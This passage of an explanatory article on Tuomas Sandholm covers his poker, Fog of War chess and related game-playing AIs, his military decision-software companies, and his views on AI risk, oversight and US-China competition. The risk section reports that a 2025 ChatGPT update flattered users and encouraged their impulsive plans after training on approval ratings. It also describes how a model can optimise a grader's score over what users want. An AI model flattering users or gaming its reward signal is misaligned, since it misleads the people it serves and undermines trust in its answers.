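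The second part replaces the coarse sections during play. When a hand reaches the third betting round, Libratus works out a new strategy for the rest of it, considering each possible set of cards separately. This is difficult because the right strategy depends on what both players would have done in other parts of the game. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint, and an opponent could exploit this by playing differently.

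To avoid introducing weaknesses when it calculates a new strategy, Libratus gives an imaginary opponent the option to leave with the chips their hand would be worth under the blueprint. Suppose a pair of kings is worth 300 chips. An opponent with kings can take the 300 chips or play on against the new strategy. If playing on would bring 350, the new strategy is weak against kings, and Libratus tries to correct it. Each possible hand has its own offer, so Libratus can't improve against likely hands by leaving itself open to others. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the blueprint's estimates are off by at most some amount, a worst-case opponent can win at most twice that amount more than they could against the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

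They tested this on three smaller forms of poker, where they could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or mbb. In one game, the older method raised the possible loss from 41 to 397 mbb, while the new one cut it to about 10. In another, the older method did better, at 5.5 mbb against 22.6, but only the new one improved on the blueprint by a wide margin in all three games.

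Libratus also recalculates when an opponent makes a bet that isn't in the blueprint. A bet of $150 needs a different response from a bet of $100 or $200, and rounding it to either loses money. In a small test game, recalculating reduced the possible loss from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind (mbb).

In the first two rounds, however, Libratus normally rounded an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size in its blueprint. Its third part filled the gaps this left. Each night, it chose first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, computed responses to them and added those responses by morning. The opponents' bets determined which gaps it filled, but the responses did not rely on their personal habits and would work against anyone.

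Most of Libratus's strength came from recalculating. Its blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the laboratory's 2016 champion program, by 8 mbb (margin of error 15). With recalculation, Libratus beat the same program by 63 mbb (margin of error 28).

### Claudico's loss and Libratus's win

Sandholm's programs had first played professionals two years earlier. From 24 April to 8 May 2015, Claudico, which he built with Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried, played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Each played 20,000 hands, for a total of 80,000. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that the players worked in pairs to reduce the role of luck. When Polk received good cards against Claudico's bad ones, Les played the same hand with the cards reversed.

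Claudico lost by more than 90 mbb per hand. The organizers called this a statistical tie, and poker players objected. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) places the result "on the very edge of the statistical test", so the organizers could fairly say that luck might explain the loss. "Tie" was still a poor word, because failing to rule out luck does not show that the two sides were equal, and the best estimate was a clear loss of about 7,200 big blinds over the match. Claudico had used the older, unsafe way of recalculating during play.

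Libratus played its match at the same casino in January 2017. Les and Kim returned, joined by Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, and the four played 120,000 hands over 20 days. They shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 depended on how far each finished ahead of the weakest of the four, so even a losing player had reason to keep trying. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) lists the casino, Intel and Sandholm's own company Optimized Markets among the sponsors.

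Libratus beat all four players, winning an average of 147 mbb per hand and a total of 17,640 big blinds, or about $1.76 million in chips. If the hands were independent, luck would produce a result this strong about 0.02 percent of the time. They were not quite independent, since the humans adapted and Libratus changed overnight, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that he had given the program a 50-50 chance.

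### DeepStack and the claim to be first

A rival program had already beaten professionals by then. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built by researchers in Alberta and Prague that played 33 professionals online in late 2016. Eleven of them completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. Like Libratus, DeepStack recalculates its strategy during each hand, and the two groups developed this method independently. Early in a hand, DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play. This lets it calculate a response to any bet from the start of the hand, whereas Libratus rounds early bets to a nearby size.

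Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and that its developers never showed it beating the best earlier programs. DeepStack's developers can point to its earlier date and to a different kind of test, in which one program searches for weaknesses in another's strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that the searching program won between 721 and 4,675 mbb per hand against Hyperborean, a strong program of the older type, but lost to DeepStack. Brown and Sandholm measured worst-case losses only in smaller games.

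In *Libratus*, a short 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm call the program "the first—and so far only—AI to defeat top human professionals". The claim holds if "top" means the leading specialists. DeepStack beat professionals at this game first, but Libratus faced stronger opponents over a much longer match.

### Six players

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm followed Libratus with Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even over time whatever the opponent does (Fortune, 2019), but this guarantee does not extend to games with more players.

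A small game shows how this happens. Three people each choose heads or tails, and if one of them differs from the other two, that person pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. If two of them instead always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. The other two need not have conspired, because "everyone always chooses heads" is also an equilibrium and they may have settled on that one.

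Pluribus therefore had to be judged by its results in play. Like Libratus, it starts from a blueprint, but it looks only a few moves ahead during play. Where its search stops, it lets each player choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, rather than relying on a single value for the position. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won about 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. This is good evidence that it was the better player, though much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. According to the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019), the Army and the National Science Foundation funded the mathematics, and Facebook funded the poker work.

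### Fog of War chess and Stratego

In poker, unlike in most games with hidden information, the players see the same bets and the same shared cards. Only the private cards are unknown, and two players can hold them in only about 1.6 million combinations. In Fog of War chess, players win by capturing the king and see only the squares their own pieces can move to, so each side's view of the board is private. A program that accounted for everything one player might think the other thinks, and so on, might have to consider 10^18 positions.

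*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that cuts this chain short. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually fewer than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It drops a position from its calculation if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is not the actual one. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for what remains, looks further ahead along promising lines, and repeats until its time runs out. It uses the ordinary chess program Stockfish to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Dropping positions can in theory lead to mistakes, because some of them may matter.

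Obscuro scored 85 percent over 1,000 games against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm had also written. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength, and in August 2024 it beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4. The games were fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, as is usual in this form of chess. Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was stronger than this player, but too few to measure precisely by how much.

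Zhang and Sandholm also replaced Stockfish's evaluation of positions with a crude count of pieces and visible squares. This version scored only 18 percent against the full Obscuro, but 55 percent against the older program. The new search therefore accounts for part of the progress, but Obscuro also benefits greatly from decades of work on ordinary chess. For games without an engine like Stockfish, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the values of positions through self-play and using a model of the opponent to decide which positions to sample.

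Ataraxos, the Stratego program of September 2026, works much like this. According to Zewe, its senior author is Sandholm's former student Gabriele Farina, and its lead author is Samuel Sokota, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. Sandholm is not one of the authors. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes how one neural network learns to arrange a player's 40 pieces, another to move them, and a third to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. A search then improves each move during play. Training cost a few thousand dollars. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which draws on a report in Ars Technica.

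Zhang and Sandholm had called Fog of War chess the turn-based game with the most hidden information in which a program was superhuman. That is no longer true, because Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego, which has more hidden information. Other researchers have done without search during play, Sandholm's favorite tool. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network for seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Schmid had earlier worked on DeepStack.

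### Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot

Sandholm has always presented poker as a test for methods with wider uses, and he founded two companies to sell them. It is unclear when the older one, Strategic Machine, was founded, but Sandholm listed it as an affiliation in 2017, and by the end of that year it held an exclusive license to the Libratus technology, according to Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed*. He says it serves recreational games, business negotiation, pricing, finance, cybersecurity, political campaigns and medical treatment planning. He names no customers and gives no results, so outsiders can't tell which of these are working products rather than ambitions.

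Strategy Robot sells to governments. Sandholm started it in early 2018, according to Card Player, a poker magazine. Spice (2020) lists war gaming, intelligence, cybersecurity, designing military forces and planning possible courses of action among its fields.

Strategy Robot's best-documented contract was with the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, it ran from December 2020 to August 2022 and was worth $2,699,987, all of which the government committed. The contract came from a program for small businesses and followed a smaller first phase. In its proposal, the company argues that most military situations are imperfect-information games, but that planners rely on simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel", which explore few of the options open to either side. It adds that it had been working since November 2018 on a class of planning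 problems for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer.

Card Player reports that the Army awarded the company a larger contract in August 2018, worth $10 million over two years. This contract is harder to confirm. Quartz gives the same figure but credits it to Wired, so the two reports may not be independent. The work for the Joint Chiefs began three months after that award and may have been part of it. Quartz reports that the Army separately gave Sandholm's university laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years. Part of that money was for a proposal to use game theory to steer the evolution of living organisms, for example to defeat a disease.

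None of these records shows whether the software has improved a military plan. Sandholm confirmed to CBS News, in *Can AI be trusted in warfare?*, that the principles behind his poker programs now apply to military strategy, operations and tactics, but he would not discuss particular uses. Success at poker is only indirect evidence that the software improves military plans. Neil Burch, one of DeepStack's developers, told Card Player in 2015 that games make good test problems because their rules are clear and scoring is easy. A military planner, by contrast, has to estimate what an enemy can do and what each outcome is worth, and a strategy computed from those estimates is safe only to the extent that they are right.

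## What Sandholm says about AI risk, human oversight and military use

Sandholm has expressed his views on the dangers of AI mostly in interviews and lectures. His fullest known statement on risk is from December 2018, and his latest reported remarks on AI and society are from November 2025.

### Trucks that drive in circles

Sandholm was more optimistic than worried about AI in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tuomas Sandholm*, recorded at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Metacast's *Tuomas Sandholm* (2018) dates the episode to 28 December. Sandholm named climate change and nuclear war as the main threats. He called value misalignment, in which an AI system pursues an objective that differs from what people want, "a fairly theoretical worry".

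Sandholm has been concerned about the environment since he was about ten, when the cod disappeared from the waters around Helsinki, possibly because of pollution. In 2017 he told Pittsburgh Magazine that he wanted to "do something for the planet". By 2020 he had commissioned a couple of market studies on how his technology might help against climate change, but he told Aalto University that he had not found a "killer application".

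To explain his view of misalignment, he told Fridman a story from his transport work in the late 1980s. Somebody had heard that a haulage business should make heavy use of its trucks, and suggested this as the program's objective. Sandholm answered that the best plan would then be to fill the trucks and drive them in circles, which would deliver nothing. He never gave the program that objective.

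Adding a rule that every order must arrive would not have solved the problem if the program still maximized the share of kilometers that trucks drive loaded. A truck that carries a load 100 kilometers and comes back empty scores 50 percent. If it makes a 200-kilometer detour on the way out, it drives 300 of its 400 kilometers loaded and scores 75 percent. The company wants to deliver its orders as cheaply as possible. Full trucks are often a sign of that, but a program that maximizes only the loaded share will also choose routes that keep trucks full and cost more.

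Sandholm accepted that the problem is real in principle, and that a computer can make it worse because it will pursue a bad objective further than a person with some common sense would. But in about thirty years of building practical systems, he had not seen the problem cause any harm.

Sandholm is arguing from his experience with programs whose objectives people write down as formulas. In his story, someone who understood the program caught the mistake before it ran. That is weaker evidence about systems whose objectives nobody can inspect. Research in his own field has also moved faster than he expected. According to Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, when Sandholm took up poker research he did not expect a computer to beat the best players, "at least not in my lifetime". His own program did so about twelve years later.

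### The evidence since 2018

Developers of large language models cannot write down everything they want as a formula, so in one common form of training, a grader scores the model's answers and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to do what people want or to get high scores, and the two look alike as long as the grader rewards what people want.

A researcher could tell the two apart by teaching a model that its users want short answers but its grader prefers long ones. If the model then writes long answers, it is optimizing for the score rather than for the users.

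Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and concluded that this had probably helped to weaken the part of the signal that kept flattery in check. Approval is often a sign of a useful answer, as full trucks are often a sign of an efficient haulage firm, but a model can also earn approval by flattery. So misalignment has appeared in practice, and Sandholm's 2018 observation no longer holds for AI in general.

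The best reply on his side is that his own systems work differently. In a kidney exchange, people decide what makes one plan better than another, and the program can only choose among compatible trades. The formula expressing those criteria is the program's whole objective, so there is no separate grader. The program can also prove that no other plan scores higher. Libratus similarly had a mathematical limit on how much its recalculated strategies could lose. These are good reasons to prefer such a program when people can specify the task precisely.

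However, a proof of this kind shows only that the program has met its objective, not that the objective was right. A program designed to maximize the use of trucks could prove that the best plan was to drive them in circles. Kidney exchange has had a milder version of this problem, because the plan that includes the most transplants may not lead to the most operations. The guarantees are also weaker for Pluribus and Obscuro, which play harder games, and none of them applies to language models.

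### Human goals and two-way oversight

Sandholm has long divided the work between people, who describe the problem, and computers, which solve it. In a 2017 interview included in Antoine Buteau's collection of quotations, *Lessons from Tuomas Sandholm*, he calls this division "modeling versus solving". In a military or business problem, modeling means saying who the players are, what each can do and how much each outcome is worth to them, and solving means computing what to do.

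Sandholm devoted two award talks in 2021 to the human role in superhuman AI. His lecture for the Engelmore Award, which Spice (2020) reported in *Sandholm Wins AAAI Engelmore Award*, was titled "What Can and Should Humans Contribute to Superhuman AI". His talk for the McCarthy Award was titled "Developing and Using Superhuman AIs: What can Humans Contribute?"

His latest reported answer comes from Coconote's *Game Theory, AI, and Kidney Exchange* (2025), an app-made summary of an interview, so the wording may not be his. According to the summary, people should choose the goals and algorithms should find the best way to meet them. In kidney exchange, possible goals include the number of transplants, the years of life they add, and priority for patients who are hard to match. One plan might provide ten transplants, while another provides nine but adds more years of life in total. A computer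 can find the best plan by either measure, but people first have to decide which measure to use.

People can also make mistakes after they have set the goal. In a CBS interview with Ted Koppel on 1 October 2023, Sandholm agreed that humans should oversee AI, but added that "there should also be AI oversight of humans". He said the balance between the two would shift over time. CBS News does not report him saying in which direction, but his reasons suggest that he expects AI's share to grow. He said that humans make almost all the mistakes he sees and overrate their own decisions. According to Antoine Buteau, Sandholm told Pittsburgh Quarterly in 2024 that AI "can make better decisions than humans" and will improve the world by doing so.

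Kidney exchange illustrates the case for people and AI overseeing each other. A program with data on every patient-donor pair could warn a hospital when a local swap would block a larger cycle of transplants. But people would have to write the standard the program uses to evaluate the hospital's decision, and a bad standard could lead it to flag good decisions.

Human oversight also depends on people keeping the skills to check a machine. Coconote's summary reports that Sandholm worries about mental decline from overuse of generative AI, and that he has seen a gap in class between homework done with such tools and exam results. If professionals lose skills in the same way, the human side of his two-way oversight will weaken. The summary does not say whether he draws this conclusion.

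### When to trust a machine's advice

In the same CBS program, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed what a commander would do if an AI system recommended action A but everything in the commander's training pointed to action B. Martell thought the choice would depend on whether training with the system had built trust in it. Jason Les, who lost to Libratus, had been through something similar. He first thought the program's way of playing was wrong, and came to trust it only after thousands of hands.

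In a lecture to US Army intelligence planners, Sandholm also advised them to judge AI experts partly by whether their systems had gone into real use and how long they had kept running. There is "nothing better, because anybody can talk", he said, according to the Association of the U.S. Army's *U.S., Army Must Step Up Investment in AI*. The article gives no year for the lecture, but a remark about his first trips to China in 2009 places it in about 2019.

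A track record is especially useful for programs like his because their individual decisions are hard to judge. Les observed that an AI might play a certain hand 13 percent of the time, so someone who sees it played once can't tell whether that was a mistake or part of the 13 percent. In poker, the results of thousands of hands can show how well the program plays. But a commander may face a particular kind of crisis only once, and the value of a record from exercises depends on how realistic the exercises were. That is one reason to ask for an explanation of the program's decisions as well.

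Michèle Flournoy, a former US under-secretary of defense, set a stricter standard in the same program, saying that the military should use only AI that is safe, secure, responsible, explainable and trustworthy. She also did not expect AI to make large decisions about how to conduct a campaign, given American values and existing norms.

### China and the Pentagon

In the lecture of about 2019, Sandholm told the Army that the United States still led China in AI. But he estimated that China's national and regional governments together were "probably investing 100-to-1" compared with the US government. The Association of the U.S. Army does not say how he arrived at that ratio. He called it "a very scary thing" that Chinese researchers were submitting more papers to the top conferences and journals than researchers from any other country.

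By 2023 he thought China had caught up. He told CBS News that year that the two countries were "kind of on par" overall, and that China was much better at bringing AI into its armed forces. He said the possibility of falling behind in AI for military decisions kept him up at night. This seems to be his latest public comparison of the two countries.

Flournoy shared his sense of urgency. She argued that if China moved against Taiwan, the war could be over before new equipment arrived. She was less certain about China's progress, saying nobody knew exactly how fast it was moving. Koppel asked whether the United States would keep to its ethical limits if an opponent ignored them, and pointed to the atomic bombings of 1945. Flournoy agreed this was a fair objection and said she hoped the country would keep its principles.

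Sandholm has a commercial interest in this debate. His company Strategy Robot sells decision software to the Pentagon, which has more reason to buy the software if it fears falling behind. He gave both warnings after founding the company. He describes its aim as giving the United States and its allies "a superior AI capability", while the Alfred Kordelin Foundation describes it more broadly as helping democratic nations get the best tools for planning their defense. The Department of Defense also supports his academic work through its Vannevar Bush fellowship. He may be right about China, but his estimates need support from people with less at stake.

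On the ethics of this work, Sandholm says that it follows existing Pentagon policy and that air-to-air combat avoids dilemmas about civilians, according to Coconote's summary. The first point fits his division between ends and means, since it leaves the customer to decide what is acceptable. The second is reasonable for fighter pilots over open sea, but according to the same summary, the company's software also covers drone swarms, carrier groups and nuclear deterrence. Civilians could be at risk in all of these.

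The nuclear work also concerns one of the two threats he named in 2018. *Podcasts*, a thread on a Finnish investor forum, describes an episode (probably the same interview) in which he discusses models for preventing nuclear escalation. Such a model might show a government that a move it considers defensive would lead its opponent to strike first. It could also give the government false confidence if its assumptions about what the opponent's leaders value and fear are wrong.

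Martin and Kelly (2026) use game theory to argue against racing China at all. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. A simple example shows what such a conclusion depends on. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the United States on an arbitrary scale, and China faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

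| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **US races** | 4 | 2 |

Here the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Suppose that racing is dangerous in itself, because a country in a hurry may build systems it can't control, and that this danger lowers a racing country's payoff by 1.5. If China holds back, the United States gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it does better to hold back. If China races, the United States gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it does better to race. Each country will then hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If the danger lowers the payoff by more than 2, each does better to hold back whatever the other does.

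Martin and Kelly write about frontier AI in general, while Sandholm's fear concerns military decision software, which may be easier to develop in secret. But the danger of the technology itself matters in both cases. Someone who considers misalignment a theoretical worry, as Sandholm did in 2018, will see little danger in racing and more reason to fear being left behind.
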